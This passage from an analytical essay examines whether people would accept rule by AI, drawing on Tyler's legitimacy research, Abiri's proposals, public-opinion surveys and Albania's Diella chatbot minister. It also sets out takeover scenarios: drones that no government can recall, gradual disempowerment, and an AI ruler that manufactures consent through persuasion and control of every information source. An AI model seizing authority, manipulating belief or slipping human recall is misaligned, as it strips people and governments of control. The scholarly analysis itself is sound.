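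Court rulings would also be evidence of whether machines authorise force. After a wrongful killing, a government can name the commander responsible or say that the system selected the victim. If judges accepted the second answer as a complete defence, they would be treating the machine's choice as sufficient authority for the use of force.

In war, the danger is that automated defences start the fighting. Two states' drones might exchange fire over a disputed sea before either government knew about it. If both governments could order a ceasefire within the hour and their weapons stopped firing, they would still control whether the fighting continued, though not how it started. A government that wanted to stop but whose weapons no longer responded to its orders would have lost the final say over the war.

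Jamming makes this harder to prevent. Engineers in Ukraine gave drones the ability to attack without a radio link, and a drone without a link cannot receive an order to stop. That hardly matters in the last few seconds of a flight, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But if an army sends out drones that search for targets and attack by themselves for a week, the officer who launched them cannot withdraw permission when a ceasefire begins on the second day.

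## Whether people would accept rule by AI

A fleet of drones that no government could recall would end a state's monopoly on force, but whoever commanded the fleet would replace the state in Weber's sense only if people believed the commander had a right to rule. Researchers can study this belief with surveys and experiments.

Belief in a ruler's legitimacy also has practical value for the ruler. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes the political theorist David Beetham, who argued that rulers without legitimacy need far more coercion, which is expensive. Only force protects their power, so it can collapse very quickly.

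### Fair treatment and obedience

The psychologist Tom Tyler ran the best-known study of why people obey, reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984, interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and asked about their views of the police and courts, any recent dealings with them, and how far they obeyed the law themselves. A year later, the interviewers questioned a random 804 of these people again, so that Tyler could check whether those who had changed their minds about the authorities had also changed their behaviour.

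Tyler compared the fear of getting caught with two other reasons for obeying the law: believing that a law is morally right and believing that the authorities are legitimate. In USINFO's *Obeying the Law in America*, he writes that legitimacy and morality both influenced compliance. People's views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts used fair procedures, and much less on whether they got the result they wanted.

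*The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others* describes a survey of Chicago traffic court. Judges often dismissed tickets without a hearing, because the police officer had not turned up or because they thought coming to court was punishment enough. Many of these defendants went home unhappy even though they had won.

An AI judge that always reached the right result could lose support if people did not feel it had listened to them. An AI judge could also gain support that its decisions did not deserve, because it could listen to every defendant for hours.

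An AI would probably lose support if it enforced an unpopular law, even with perfect fairness. In an experiment with about 500 participants, *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* varied how fairly a police department behaved and what it punished. The department's average legitimacy score was 4.29 when it behaved fairly and 3.57 when it did not. The score was 4.50 when participants disapproved of the punished act, but only 3.36 when they approved of it.

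What people count as fair also varies between countries. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors*, a study of Guangzhou, cites Chinese research in which the lawfulness of police conduct mattered more than fair procedure. People there might accept a machine that never broke a rule more readily than people in Chicago would.

It is less certain that fair treatment causes obedience. Tyler's respondents reported their own behaviour, and someone who admires the police may be less willing to admit breaking the law. When police in Queensland, Australia, used a script at roadside breath tests to explain what they were doing and ask for drivers' views, drivers thought better of the police. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* finds support for many of the theory's predictions,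 but the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that nobody had shown fairer policing makes people break fewer laws.

### Abiri on systems that work but lack recognition

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, builds on Tyler's work to argue that people might not recognise an AI as an authority even if it served them well. His main precedent is social media, which let far more people publish and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

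Abiri sees three sources of trouble. The first is opacity, because even a correct decision looks arbitrary if people cannot tell why a system made it. The second is private authorship, because companies write rules that affect the public much as laws do. Meta set up its Oversight Board, a court-like body, to review decisions about what users may post. Abiri thinks such a board can make the decisions fairer but cannot justify Meta having this power at all. The third is automated administration, because an agency that gives its work to software may stop giving reasons, consulting the public and hearing appeals, the practices that made its power look lawful.

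Abiri proposes three remedies: integration, familiarity and contestation. For an AI that decides disability claims, integration means that a legislature or agency publicly adopts the system's rules. Familiarity means that claimants can find those rules in plain language, in a form they already know from other public bodies, with a record of every change. Contestation means that a refused claimant gets a prompt review by someone impartial who can reverse the decision. His earlier article goes further and proposes that citizens help write a constitution that companies would use to train all frontier models in their country.

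Even the outward forms of law seem to make authority more acceptable. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality raised the perceived legitimacy of policies as controversial as online censorship, though fair treatment had a larger effect. He warns that organisations can exploit this by publishing rules and holding consultations that change nothing.

Social media is a limited precedent for public acceptance of rule by AI. More than three billion people a day still use Meta's apps, which suggests that people may distrust an authority for years without leaving it. But these users were free to leave, and Meta could not tax or imprison them. People might demand much more from an AI with those powers.

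Abiri's remedies would also work better for an AI that serves a state than for one that replaces the state. An AI ruling in its own name could publish its rules and offer appeals to another AI, but it would have no public authority above it.

### What surveys find

IE University in Spain asked the question most directly. In its 2019 survey of eight European countries, a quarter of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI with access to respondents' data. Just over half of the Europeans (51%) were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of Americans opposed it.

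These figures predate ChatGPT and are easy to overinterpret. The 2021 question was about giving an AI some seats in a parliament, where human members could still outvote it. The question also began with a cut in the number of politicians, which many people would welcome whoever took the seats.

More recent surveys show that people distinguish sharply between tasks. In IE University's 2024 survey of Europeans, 79% supported using AI for public services such as managing traffic, and 75% supported its use by police and armed forces for surveillance, including face recognition. But 64% opposed using it for parole decisions. Respondents seem more willing to let AI find people than decide what happens to them, even though surveillance is also a coercive use of state power.

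The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of about 5,000 American adults. Around 70% wanted AI to have at least a small role in detecting benefit fraud, and around 60% said the same of identifying criminal suspects, but most wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Half of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

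The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, surveys about 1,000 people at a time from some 70 countries. In 2025 its participants trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives or the companies that made the chatbots. This is a problem for Abiri's argument, because people who distrust a company may still trust its product. But it is also poor evidence of support for AI rule, since a person may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form without wanting it to set the tax.

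### Advice and the final say

Experiments can separate these roles by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only who makes it. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich did this in 2020 with 572 people in Germany, using a decision about the European Union's budget. Participants read that politicians decided alone, that an AI decided alone, or that the two worked together.

Respondents thought politicians acting alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the quality of the process and the results no lower when politicians worked with an AI. They tended to see an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

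If this result holds more widely, people would resist a government that openly handed power to an AI, but would accept one that took the AI's advice. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might therefore meet little resistance, as long as the public believed that humans still made the decisions. The public could be shocked to learn that this was no longer true, but an opinion poll taken beforehand would not predict that reaction.

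### Punishment and war

In 2022, the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested attitudes to AI judges, using cases that included bail and criminal sentencing. Participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges. But the gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand, and in some comparisons participants considered an AI hearing no less fair than a human court proceeding. This fits Tyler's emphasis on procedure and suggests that opposition to AI punishment is less fixed than the parole figure implies.

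At the end of 2020, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. 62% opposed their use and 21% supported it. An earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became less hostile to such weapons if told that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them.

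None of these studies tested whether people would accept a machine whose decisions nobody could overturn. The AI judge operated under a legal system, and most respondents to the weapons poll were presumably thinking of attacks on other people. The Pew and IE surveys covered identifying and watching people, which leaves an officer to decide whether to detain them. Someone who supports face recognition might react quite differently to a robot that came to arrest them and could not be argued with.

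### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system a place in its cabinet, at least in name. The system, Diella, had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised to take decisions on public tenders away from ministries and put them "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. He said this would make tenders "100% incorruptible".

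The appointment gave Diella much less power than that. The president's decree made Rama responsible for the virtual minister, and its avatar used his speaking time to address parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that the avatar complained of being called unconstitutional by critics and said this had "hurt". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still technically a chatbot five months later, and cited an IT expert who said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

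The opposition in Albania has protested, and the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued. She says she agreed to their use only for a digital assistant, and is seeking €1 million. Policy experts writing for European Western Balkans (2025) objected that Rama had made the appointment without a constitutional basis, public debate or an independent watchdog. DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

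Albania's AI minister can't be tempted by bribes, but the people who write its instructions might be, which also weakens the claim about corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built it of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

On 8 October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament to the decrees on Diella, the "virtual minister". In a statement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, which Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarised in November,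 it described Diella as a program for processing procurement data. It found that the constitutional rules for ministers do not apply to Diella, which is legally neither a minister nor a ministry. The majority accepted that Diella has no authority of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the disputed parts of the decrees.

Rama's plans have become more modest too. In November he said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and help prepare tenders and evaluate bids. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, people will still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by next autumn, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

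Diella is weak evidence about whether people would obey an AI, because it has not given them any orders. The new system could provide better evidence. Rama says 23% of Albanian public contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid. If companies came to trust the process, more of them should bid, and losing bidders should file fewer appeals. The government would have to publish the numbers of bids and appeals, and an independent body would have to check that companies were not just afraid to complain.

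### Obeying without approving

One objection to all the survey evidence is that people's stated approval may predict little about whether they would obey. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" software estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and issued demands for repayment when the estimate did not match what they had reported. The method was unlawful and many people disputed their debts, but the government still recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people before a lawsuit forced it to refund the money.

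People sometimes follow a machine's directions even when it has no legal authority. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke while a robot offered to guide people out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just watched it get lost. In a 2013 study, an experimenter told participants to keep renaming computer files for up to 80 minutes. Twelve of 14 continued to the end when the experimenter was human, and six of 13 did so when it was a small robot.

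The objection is right that a poll showing 60% opposition to AI rule does not mean that 60% would disobey. Likewise, some of the Europeans who would give an AI seats in parliament might refuse to pay a tax it had voted for. But in the Australian cases, people were obeying a state with debt collectors, and the participants in the robot experiments knew that university researchers were in charge. Their obedience does not show that any of them thought the machine had a right to command them.

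A city could use parking fines to test whether people accept an AI's decisions. It could randomly assign 10,000 cases to an official or an AI, tell each driver which had decided the case, and wait three months before enforcing payment. If 80% of drivers paid the official's fines and 60% paid the AI's, the difference would show how much authority the city lost by letting an AI decide. If the rates were the same, opinion surveys would have exaggerated the problem. People might still behave differently towards an AI that answered to nobody than towards one that worked for a city.

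### Making people believe, or not needing them to

A capable AI ruler might also change what people believe. Belief that came from propaganda would still count as legitimacy in Weber's sense.

Current models can change minds to some extent. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But participants had agreed to talk to the models about a particular issue, and could hear other views as soon as they finished.

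Competition between sources of information may matter more than any one model's skill at persuasion. Suppose 30% of a population thinks an AI is entitled to rule, and each year it persuades a tenth of the doubters. If nobody changes back, 76% will believe this after ten years. If critics win back a tenth of the believers each year, the figure will be only 48%, and it will never pass 50%. A ruler that controlled every chatbot and newspaper could prevent critics from winning people back. To test how durable such persuasion is, researchers could take people whom a model had convinced and give some of them regular access to a rival model for a year. If most of that group kept their new belief, manufactured consent would be a serious possibility even in an open society.

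A ruler that used AI to watch everyone and armed machines to control the streets might not need people to see it as legitimate, or might at least last much longer without legitimacy than one that relied on human forces. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million, but the government still fell in 1989. On 9 October that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces held their fire.

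It would also be hard to tell a feared ruler from a popular one, because frightened people lie to pollsters. Researchers can partly get around this with a list experiment. They ask half the respondents how many of three public figures they support, and give the other half the same list with the ruler added. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, about 60% support the ruler, though no respondent has had to say so. When political scientists tried this in Russia in 2015, they estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, somewhat lower than when they asked directly. The method depends on respondents trusting that nobody can identify their answers, and they might not trust this if an AI recorded everything they said.

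A breakdown in enforcement would be more revealing. After the German occupiers arrested Denmark's police in 1944, robberies in Copenhagen rose roughly tenfold, but most Danes went on obeying ordinary laws. If an AI ruler's cameras and drones failed for a month and most of its subjects kept paying taxes and accepting its courts' judgments, that would be strong evidence that they believed in its right to rule. If they stopped within days, that would show it had been ruling by force.
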